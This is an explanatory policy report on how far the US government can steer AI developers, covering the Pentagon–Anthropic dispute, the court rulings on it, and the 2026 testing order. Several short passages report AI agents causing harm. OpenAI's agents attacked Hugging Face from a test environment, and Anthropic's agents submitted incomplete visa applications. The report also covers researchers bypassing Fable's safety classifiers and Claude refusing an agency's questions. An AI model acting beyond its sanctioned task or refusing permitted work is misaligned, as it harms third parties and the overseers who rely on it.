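He also assumes the government will tax the extra income at the historical average rate. It might collect less if AI shifts income from wages to profits, which the United States generally taxes more lightly. A Yale team modelled a slow boost to growth from AI and found little change in federal revenue in 2030, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). Wagener's November estimate for that year is $47 billion in extra revenue.

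Wagener's estimate leaves out any harm that state laws prevent. It also treats state AI laws as a general obstacle to adoption, though many have narrow aims. Deepfakes and chatbot safety were the most pressing subjects for state lawmakers in 2025, according to a review cited by CFO Dive, and a law against deepfakes is unlikely to stop an accountant from using AI. Conflicting state rules may well cost businesses money, but the estimate does not reliably show how much.

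### Relying on what companies report

Building AI faster without federal testing leaves officials dependent on what companies tell them. Under the accord, a company's own staff, auditor and directors would learn about a dangerous fault, but the accord doesn't require them to tell the government.

Even an honest company may not yet know enough to say reliably whether its model is safe. The White House acknowledged in the Action Plan that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output" and recommended more research on the problem. Government testers might find a fault that the company's tests missed.

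Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, welcomed the voluntary testing framework that Trump ordered in June 2026. But he said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", Newsday reported.

The administration says officials can learn what they need by talking to developers. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, called in October for "candid and comprehensive" dialogue that would keep government informed without "holding people back" (MeriTalk, 2026). He also said that companies are responsible if their products hack a website. That responsibility gives a company a reason to ask for help early, but also to keep quiet about a fault that could expose it to blame or delay a release.

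Besides dialogue, Clayton is considering making companies report incidents. As a reason, he cited tests in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. With mandatory reporting, officials would learn of harm only after it had happened, but releases wouldn't be delayed. Testing a model before release could warn officials earlier, but it might cause the delay that Clayton wants to avoid.

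## The view that government will matter little

People give five reasons for expecting Washington to matter little: private money far exceeds public money, technology changes faster than law, companies shape the rules meant for them, rival states will build whatever America holds back, and a government that relies on companies to report their own faults may have little control over them, even if it wants more. Few people believe all five, and some of the best arguments for them come from people who want government to do more.

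### Private money

The four AI contracts the Pentagon awarded in July 2025 were worth at most $800 million in total. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an April 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, puts American capital spending on AI in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if the figure were only $200 billion, the contracts would equal at most 0.4% of it, so a developer could lose the government as a customer and keep building.

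Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate the whole economy, makes a more sweeping argument in a blog post titled "The future of AI is already written". Its founders think physical limits and economic incentives largely determine which technologies people develop, and in what order. If replacing workers is more profitable than helping them, they argue, investors will eventually fund technology that replaces workers, and subsidizing technology that helps workers can only delay this.

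Luke Drago, co-founder of another startup, Workshop Labs, replies in *Technocalvinism* that societies can choose to develop some technologies ahead of others. The order can matter a great deal, even if the same technologies are eventually invented. Suppose an AI system that finds software faults and another that repairs them will both exist by 2035 whatever anyone does. If public money brings the repair system forward by two years, attackers will find fewer unrepaired faults to exploit.

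Comparing budgets also leaves out the government's power to forbid things. The Food and Drug Administration can keep an unsafe medical device off the market without outspending device makers.

### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the failure of law and regulation to keep up with technology. Legislators have to notice a problem, agree on a remedy and pass it. An agency then has to write detailed rules and hire people to enforce them. By then, the technology may have changed.

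Suppose Northlake, the invented developer, replaces its model every six months, and a new law takes 18 months to pass and another 12 to take effect. Northlake will have gone through five generations of models by then. If it speeds up to a new model every three months, it will have gone through ten, and the law will be further out of date even though Congress moved no slower.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants binding rules, but in his June 2026 essay on policy he called the machinery of government "slow and rickety". He worried that even the early actions he welcomed were at least a year behind AI's progress.

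*Radical Optionality*, by researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, argues that government should start building the capacity to oversee very powerful AI before such systems exist, because the work will take years. In *Import AI 456*, Jack Clark of Anthropic summarises the proposal as investing now in tools that governments might need in a crisis (Clark 2026). An agency that already had evaluators and legal authority could act in weeks.

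The proposal assumes great uncertainty about what future systems will be able to do, so a government could spend years building the capacity to handle the wrong danger.

### Expertise and company influence

In November 2026 the outlet India Narrative argued that the U.S. government increasingly depends on private firms to assess and control powerful AI. Until it can judge advanced systems itself, its strategy will rest on the companies' assurances, according to IANS. This somewhat overstates the problem, since CAISI already tests some models before release, though only with the developers' consent.

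Officials can remedy a lack of expertise by hiring experts, but company influence may be harder to remove. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the industry has used fear of China to promote policies from military partnerships to lighter regulation. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told the newsletter that it is an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to anything gets it done. The article also acknowledges that some people who talk about the race sincerely believe in it.

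This influence is broader than regulatory capture, because a company that persuades officials to see AI as a race may never face a proposed rule. Officials who lack expertise also have more trouble checking whether that view is accurate.

The industry doesn't always win, though. The proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws failed even after its supporters ran advertisements warning that "we can't let China get the upper hand".

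### Rival states

Vice President Vance has warned that if the United States paused AI development to work on safety, Americans could be "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the belief behind such warnings, that whoever first reaches something like AGI will use it to win a strategic advantage. On this view, if the United States held back, someone else would build the technology.

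Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the best technical case that restricting AI at home can't stop a capability from being developed elsewhere, though they reject much of the talk about a race. Their May 2026 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, compares AI with nuclear weapons. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to get, and even then they needed a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. The main techniques for building AI are widely known, and Narayanan and Kapoor think other states can match the best models within months.

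Governments might be able to control AI by restricting advanced chips, much as they restrict uranium to control nuclear weapons. The Cipher Brief article reports that China's lag shrank to two or three months despite export controls. However, *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a December 2026 opinion column in the Hindustan Times, cites a Reuters report that renewed controls were slowing China within weeks.

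In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the idea of a race is wrong as a description and a poor guide to policy. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin says that one of the biggest misunderstandings is that China would keep going if America slowed down. America has never slowed down as a country, so there has been no direct test of his claim.

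Even if U.S. rules didn't slow foreign rivals, they could still change what American companies do. A rule that made Northlake secure its test environments would protect outsiders from Northlake's accidents regardless of what a Chinese developer did. Foreign competition gives officials a reason to avoid burdensome rules, but it doesn't show that the rules would fail at home.

### AI as normal technology

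*AI as Normal Technology*, the essay for which Narayanan and Kapoor are best known, compares AI with electricity and the internet. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" but still expect it to transform the economy. They expect this to take decades, because a new method has to become a useful product and people then have to reorganise their work around it. Readers could mistake the essay for a claim that government is powerless.

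Electricity is their main example. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because the large gains came only when owners redesigned factories around production lines. A similar caution applies to AI in dangerous settings. The health software company Epic built a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on doctors who had spotted the sepsis first.

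Narayanan and Kapoor think most of AI's benefits and risks come from its use, so they want government to concentrate there. When someone asks a model to write a persuasive email, the request doesn't show whether that person is a marketer or a criminal trying to steal passwords. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the theft whether a model or a human wrote the email. They call this approach resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it.

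They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, such as licences to build models or bans on releasing model weights for anyone to download. They argue that such policies would be hard to enforce and would leave society exposed if one leading model failed or leaked. They also object that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

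Narayanan and Kapoor are skeptical of controlling AI's development, but they would still give government a large role in how people use it. They support transparency requirements for developers, reports of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and public funding for research on risks. They also credit regulation with speeding the adoption of earlier technologies. A 2000 law made electronic signatures valid, which helped online commerce, and clear federal rules for small drones in 2016 led to a rapid rise in their use.

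In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator draws an even more interventionist lesson from the word "normal". He points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two thirds of the cloud market and that their exclusive deals can shut out new competitors. He suggests the remedies governments have used on railroads and utilities, such as requiring a company to serve all customers on equal terms or, if necessary, splitting it up. A review on the legal site Jotwell likewise notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

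### What they have said since

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which answers common misreadings and announces a book planned for 2027. They also looked for agreement with their main opponents, who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent. Kapoor and colleagues (2025) found in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* that the two camps wanted similar near-term policies. Both expected AI to reach top scores on existing tests by 2028 but still fail at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029.

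The May 2026 essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who asks in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal. Thompson accepts that its effects on jobs have so far been ordinary, but thinks its dangers justify extraordinary rules on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor say an intervention is more extraordinary when it targets harms not yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for them, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They call chip export controls modest by this standard. They think voluntary tests before release could help by giving defenders time to prepare, but they object to the Pentagon labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

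They also concede that misuse can spread much faster than ordinary adoption, because criminals can use a new model without the reorganisation that a factory needs. They argue that restrictions would delay misuse by only a few months, so schools, hospitals and power grids need better defences anyway. But they admit that these defences require Congress to provide money and agencies to work together, which the federal government does badly. They blame decades of added procedure and a growing number of officials who can block a decision.

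The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, disputes much of the original essay. Its response, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, denies that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict speed limits constrain its progress, and that people can control AI adequately without aligning it. The two Princeton authors still see limits on progress. One of their essays, from August 2026, argues from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

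The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to explain on this view. "AI as Normal Technology" argued that a system would have to prove itself in less critical settings before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions, but OpenAI's agents did their damage from a test environment, before anyone had adopted them. Better defences at Hugging Face, which a policy of resilience would include, might have stopped the attack, but so might a rule on how developers run their tests.

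### How the five reasons fit together

Any of the five reasons could be true even if the other four were false. If Congress hired a thousand AI experts, investors would still outspend it and China would still have its own developers. If private investment collapsed, bills would still take just as long to pass.

Some of the reasons also weaken each other. If AI takes ten years to spread through hospitals, Congress has ten years to write rules for its use there, and the pacing problem becomes much less serious. But slow adoption doesn't give legislators more time to deal with a model that criminals can misuse on the day of its release.

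The argument from company influence is hard to reconcile with the claim that law can't affect AI, since companies would have little reason to spend money shaping rules that made no difference. The argument from rival states also assumes that rules matter, because American rules could let China catch up only if they slowed American companies down. And if staying at the frontier takes as much private capital as the first argument implies, a country with less of it should struggle to keep up.

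### Inability and unwillingness

Some people who hold this view argue that government cannot steer AI, and others argue that it will choose not to. The difference matters for forecasting because officials can change their minds in a week but may need years to acquire expertise or legal authority.

On 6 November 2026, three days after the midterm elections, Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", by which he meant AI in general, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth*. His statement and the White House accord, whose drafters chose to include no penalties, are evidence that the administration is unwilling to impose strict rules, but they don't show what would happen if a President tried. Some on Trump's side also disagree with him. In *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous*, Thayer, a fellow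 of the America First Policy Institute, writes that doing nothing is "a very risky gamble".

Evidence that government can't steer a technology has to come from attempts that failed, or from obstacles that would stop a government that wanted to act. In the 1990s, federal officials tried to restrict encryption software. They imposed export controls, proposed giving the government a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his code. Court rulings and later executive branch decisions undid the restrictions, so the effort failed partly because the government changed its mind.

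The Constitution could also prevent the government from acting, even if it wanted to. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine proposals to license AI models and to classify AI research as secret. They find that free-speech protections and administrative law, among other things, significantly limit what officials may do.

The table sets out what each reason claims and what would count against it.

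| Reason | Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Private money | Government cannot buy influence | A developer changes a model to keep a federal contract |
| Pacing problem | Government cannot act in time | An agency revises its tests before the next generation of models |
| Lack of expertise | Government cannot yet judge models | Federal testers find a danger that the company missed |
| Company influence | Government will not impose strict rules | A strict law passes despite the industry's opposition |
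| Rival states | Government cannot stop foreign developers, so it will not restrain its own | Foreign developers slow down when American ones do |

The new Congress may help to show whether government is unwilling to steer AI or unable to. Hindustan Times, citing Reuters, reports that Democrats are preparing bills for January on data centres' electricity costs, independent safety assessments and companies' liability for harm. If Trump vetoes them, that will show only that he was unwilling. The case that government is unable to steer AI will be much stronger if the bills become law and developers carry on as before.

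### Five questions that divide the four views

1. Does federal money give officials influence over developers that have far more private capital? Those who expect a state takeover think it could, if Congress spent enough.
2. Can a President use emergency orders to stop or take over a model without a new law? A takeover might depend on it, while sceptics expect courts or delay to get in the way.
3. Do controls on chips change who builds frontier AI, or do they only delay foreign developers for a while?
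4. Can Congress or the states pass binding law that changes what developers do? People who want a legal limit on the race need the answer to be yes, and those who want government to clear the way fear that the main result would be delay.
5. Can officials learn enough about a model, quickly enough, to act before it causes harm or a newer one replaces it?

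## Does federal money buy influence over developers?

Federal agencies spend a few billion dollars a year on AI research, while private companies spend hundreds of billions on AI. That gap alone doesn't determine how much influence officials have, because a developer may want things from the government other than research money, and officials can do more than cut funding to a company that refuses them.

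### Public and private spending

Civilian agencies spent roughly $3 billion a year on AI research in the mid-2020s, according to the federal office that coordinates computing research. The Pentagon's figure is larger but harder to interpret, because its fiscal 2026 budget request of $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems included about $9.4 billion for aerial drones.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

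These totals measure different things, so adding them together would be misleading. The Stanford figure counts money that investors put into AI companies. The capital spending figure covers a different year and counts what four companies pay for buildings, chips and equipment worldwide, some of it unrelated to AI. Adding the two can also count the same money twice. Suppose investors put $10 billion into Northlake, the invented developer, which pays $8 billion of it to a cloud company for computing. If the cloud company spends that $8 billion on a data centre, investment plus capital spending comes to $18 billion, although investors supplied only $10 billion. The federal figures differ too, because Congress may change a budget request and agencies may spend the money over several years.

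Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. That is about three times what civilian agencies spend on AI research in a year. The deals Anthropic has signed for chips, data centres and computing capacity could cost up to $807 billion within ten years, though some are conditional. Federal research grants could grow tenfold without making the government a main funder of frontier AI. A programme like the AGI one that the U.S.-China commission proposed in 2024 might make it a main funder, but Congress has not funded one.

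### When public money led the field

The government used to be the main funder of AI research. From the 1960s, the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, paid for much of the country's work, most of it at a few centres such as MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute used its money to build Shakey, a robot that planned its own movements. For the project, they devised A*, a shortest-route method that programmers still use in games and navigation.

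DARPA could redirect the research at these laboratories because they had few other funders. In 1969 Congress barred the Pentagon from funding research without a direct military connection, and over the next few years DARPA moved money from open-ended AI research to projects with military uses.

DARPA's most ambitious attempt to direct the field was the Strategic Computing programme, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman describe it in *Strategic Computing* (2002). Officials started it partly because Japan had announced a large computing project. They planned three military applications: a self-driving land vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The programme also paid for the faster chips, parallel computers and research on vision, speech and reasoning that these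 applications would need.

DARPA could choose what researchers worked on, but it could not ensure that the work succeeded. The self-driving vehicle could eventually follow roads at low speed but never became a useful military scout, and the programme did not produce the general machine intelligence its planners had hoped for. In the late 1980s a new manager cut the AI work, and the remaining money shifted towards high-performance computing. The programme still helped establish parallel computers, in which many processors work on a problem at once, and supported early research on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon.

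Small sums can still matter in fields where private investors have not yet put money. In 2005 DARPA offered a $2 million prize for a race of driverless cars across the Mojave Desert. Sebastian Thrun, who led the winning Stanford team, went on to lead Google's self-driving car project. A prize of that size would have little effect on a frontier AI developer today.

### Whether public research displaces private research

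Public money might displace private research if it pays for work companies would have done anyway. It might also encourage private research, for example by training scientists or funding laboratories that companies can use for later projects. Comparing industries directly can't show which happens, because governments may favour industries that are already growing.

Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen tried to get around this in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2025). A country's defense research budget depends largely on wars and threats, which have little to do with the prospects of any one industry, so they predicted each industry's defense research spending from the national total and the industry's usual share. They then measured how private research responded to the predicted changes, using data on industries in rich countries and on individual French firms. When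 government-funded research rose by 10%, privately funded research rose by 5% to 6%.

The study is good evidence that public research usually encourages private research, but its estimate doesn't apply to frontier AI, where the public share is so small. A 10% increase in public spending on civilian AI research would cost about $300 million. A 5% rise in private AI investment in response would be more than $14 billion, which is hard to believe. The study also measures how much research companies do, which can increase without any change in their direction or safeguards.

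### Current programmes

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission offers AI companies things they can't easily buy, including scientific data from the national laboratories and access to the scientists who produced it. President Trump's order of November 2025 gave the department 270 days to demonstrate a first version of the system on at least one scientific problem. The order could not provide new money, so the programme depends on what Congress appropriates. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia.

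The programme could draw developers towards physics, materials or fusion energy, but it gives officials little say over a company's other work. A developer that disliked the department's conditions could leave and still sell its models to other customers.

Some policy writers want an AI version of Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme to develop Covid vaccines. The government promised to buy vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. For instance, it agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if regulators authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. Officials could use the same method to order a product that companies now have little reason to make, such as a system that repairs faults in free software used by hospitals and power grids. The people who maintain such software can't pay much for repairs, so the product might not exist without a federal order.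 An order for a better general-purpose chatbot would change very little, because developers already have customers for one.

The Pentagon's July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are closer to ordinary purchases. Each is capped at $200 million, and the Pentagon pays less if it orders less. Its dispute with Anthropic is the best available test of how much influence over a developer such a contract gives the government.

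### The terms of the Anthropic dispute

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In 2025 the company began supplying Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. Its usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not technically enforce them or see what the Pentagon asked the models to do. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance with the limits in place, after 18 months of vetting.

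In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

The two sides disagreed about who should decide what the military may do with a model. Hegseth held that the law already set the limits and that no supplier should have a veto. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". A clause that permits all lawful uses does not protect against a use that is lawful only because Congress never foresaw it. Amodei objected to the use of Claude in autonomous weapons because he thought it was not reliable enough when a mistake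 could kill people. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk and keep it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide its services without the restrictions. The two threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

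On 26 February Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience" accept. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began cutting off access within days, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

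Anthropic replied that the government had historically reserved the label for American adversaries, and that no "intimidation or punishment" would change its position. The formal designation followed on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the case for the designation, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two courts

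The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked Trump's and Hegseth's directives and one of the designations. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) quotes her rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential adversary in this way. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and officials could still change suppliers by lawful means.

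On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and made the block permanent. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. Michael had warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the company's uncontradicted evidence showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Lin also noted that in two years of similar restrictions, nobody had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

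Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump lacked the constitutional power to order agencies to stop using its products. So her ruling does not prevent a President from changing suppliers for lawful reasons.

The appeals court in Washington, D.C., heard the challenge to the other designation. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

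The rulings differ in large part because the statutes are worded differently, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. FASCSA is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
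| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September |
| Effect | The broad ban remains blocked | The Pentagon can have Anthropic's products removed from its contracts |

The majority in Washington asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and it resolved unclear wording in the government's favour, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). It relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The judges reasoned that if a model might refuse in the same way during a battle, its maker's good intentions did not remove the danger. The dissenting judge thought that FASCSA, like the older statute, required malicious intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic later fixed the refusals.

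The courts also disagreed about motive, and the wording of the statutes can't explain that disagreement. Lin concluded that officials acted because Anthropic had criticised them in public, while the Washington majority concluded that they acted because it had refused a contract term. Hegseth's announcement strongly supports Lin's reading, since he used it to attack the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". But Anthropic had advocated AI safety for years without punishment, and the Pentagon acted only after the company refused the term.

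Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The FASCSA designation stays in force until the court agrees to rehear the case.

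### Why a designation can cost more than the contract

Anthropic reported annualized revenue of $14 billion in February 2026, a figure that projects recent sales over a full year. Its Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year.

$100 million ÷ $14 billion ≈ 0.7%

Even if the Pentagon had paid the whole $200 million in one year, the contract would have supplied only 1.4% of revenue at that rate. Anthropic's revenue then grew to $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so the contract's full two-year ceiling was worth a little more than one day's sales.

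The designation threatened far more because it affected Anthropic's other customers. Suppose a manufacturer earns $1 billion a year from the Pentagon and pays $5 million for Claude. If using Claude might endanger the $1 billion, the manufacturer will probably switch to another model, even if its lawyers think the ban is illegal. Hegseth's wording made that fear reasonable because it barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defense.

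Anthropic tried to reassure customers in March that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. More than a hundred business customers had still contacted the company with doubts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A $2 billion loss would be 20 times the contract's maximum annual payment.

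Anthropic made that estimate while seeking an injunction, so it had a reason to choose a high figure, though the government offered no evidence against the figure. The company's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, and on 19 November it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. This growth shows that the company could prosper under the narrower designation, but not what the broadest measures would have cost, because Lin's injunction had blocked them since March. Anthropic's prospectus still lists the Pentagon among the risks to its business, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

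### What the Pentagon got

The Pentagon had influence as a customer. Anthropic built the Claude Gov models for national security users, allowed them uses that it denied to the public, and agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions when the Pentagon asked. The contract can't have been the main reason for all of this, since Claude Gov came before it. The company also wanted to help American forces, and work on classified systems can impress other buyers.

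Neither the contract nor the threat of losing billions changed Anthropic's position on the last two restrictions. But the Pentagon did not need Anthropic to give in, because other developers wanted the work. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Fortune (2026) reported that by June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. Anthropic's refusal therefore changed who supplied the military more than it limited what the military could do with AI. OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer", but Amodei dismissed it to his staff as "safety theater".

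The designation also created problems for officials, because a government that wants the best model is less able to punish the company that makes it. They had to replace a model that Hegseth himself credited with "exquisite capabilities", and they soon wanted access to Anthropic's next one, Mythos. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the designation in court, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency was starting to use it.

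The Washington ruling could give officials more influence over other developers than any contract has. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the government may now be able to use FASCSA against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A developer negotiating with the Pentagon has to consider that risk before proposing a restriction. If it decides not to propose one, outsiders will see only the signed contract and won't know that the developer held back.

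## Can the executive stop a model? The order of June 2026

The Pentagon could drop Anthropic as a supplier, but that didn't take Claude off the market. In June 2026 the administration went further. On 2 June President Trump signed an order inviting developers to show the government their strongest models before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department used an older law to bar foreigners from using two of Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone.

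### The testing framework

A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported debate within the administration about models that could speed up cyberattacks. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Trump cancelled a first signing in May, saying he didn't want the government to slow down innovation. The order he eventually signed gives officials up to 30 days with a model, while an earlier draft reportedly gave them up to 90.

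The director of the National Security Agency uses the order's classified hacking test to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model", according to the White House text. A model that was very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Developers can ask whether a model they are still building is covered, but they may be unable to work it out themselves because the test is secret.

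Officials also help choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model next, such as organisations that would use it to protect critical infrastructure. If public release has to wait until the partners have finished, the government could have a model well over a month before ordinary customers do.

The clause against mandatory licensing applies only to the order's section on frontier models. Another clause preserves any powers agencies have under other laws, so Commerce could still require a licence under export law.

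The administration finished the framework by the start of August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed companies on 4 August. The framework was still unpublished in September, and CBS News reported that neither the government nor a developer had to disclose the results of a review, or even that one had happened. OpenAI's Sam Altman did say that the company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive". Without the results, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers found anything or whether OpenAI changed the model in response.

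### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different protections, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations, which used it to find and fix weaknesses in software. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with potentially harmful hacking.

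Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the administration about this on 11 June, after officials had asked for the company's feedback. According to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which relays a Politico report, senior officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross met at the White House, then spent much of 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Amodei reportedly joined three calls and argued that the officials had misunderstood the problem.

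The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. that day, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever that person was. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, and calls the order the government's most significant intervention so far in an AI company's operations.

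Lutnick justified the order by citing an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use or obtain the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters. The letter did not explain how they would do so or why these two models posed the risk. Anthropic inferred that the bypass was the reason and said officials had described the evidence to it only verbally.

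The order did not prohibit Americans from using either model, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. An ordinary account requires an email address but no passport, and a user can hide a foreign location with a virtual private network, as R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* points out. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company therefore disabled both models for all users that evening and left its older ones running.

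### The terms of return

Anthropic's technical staff met officials online almost daily and went to the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June the government let the company restore access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick wrote that the talks had made "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

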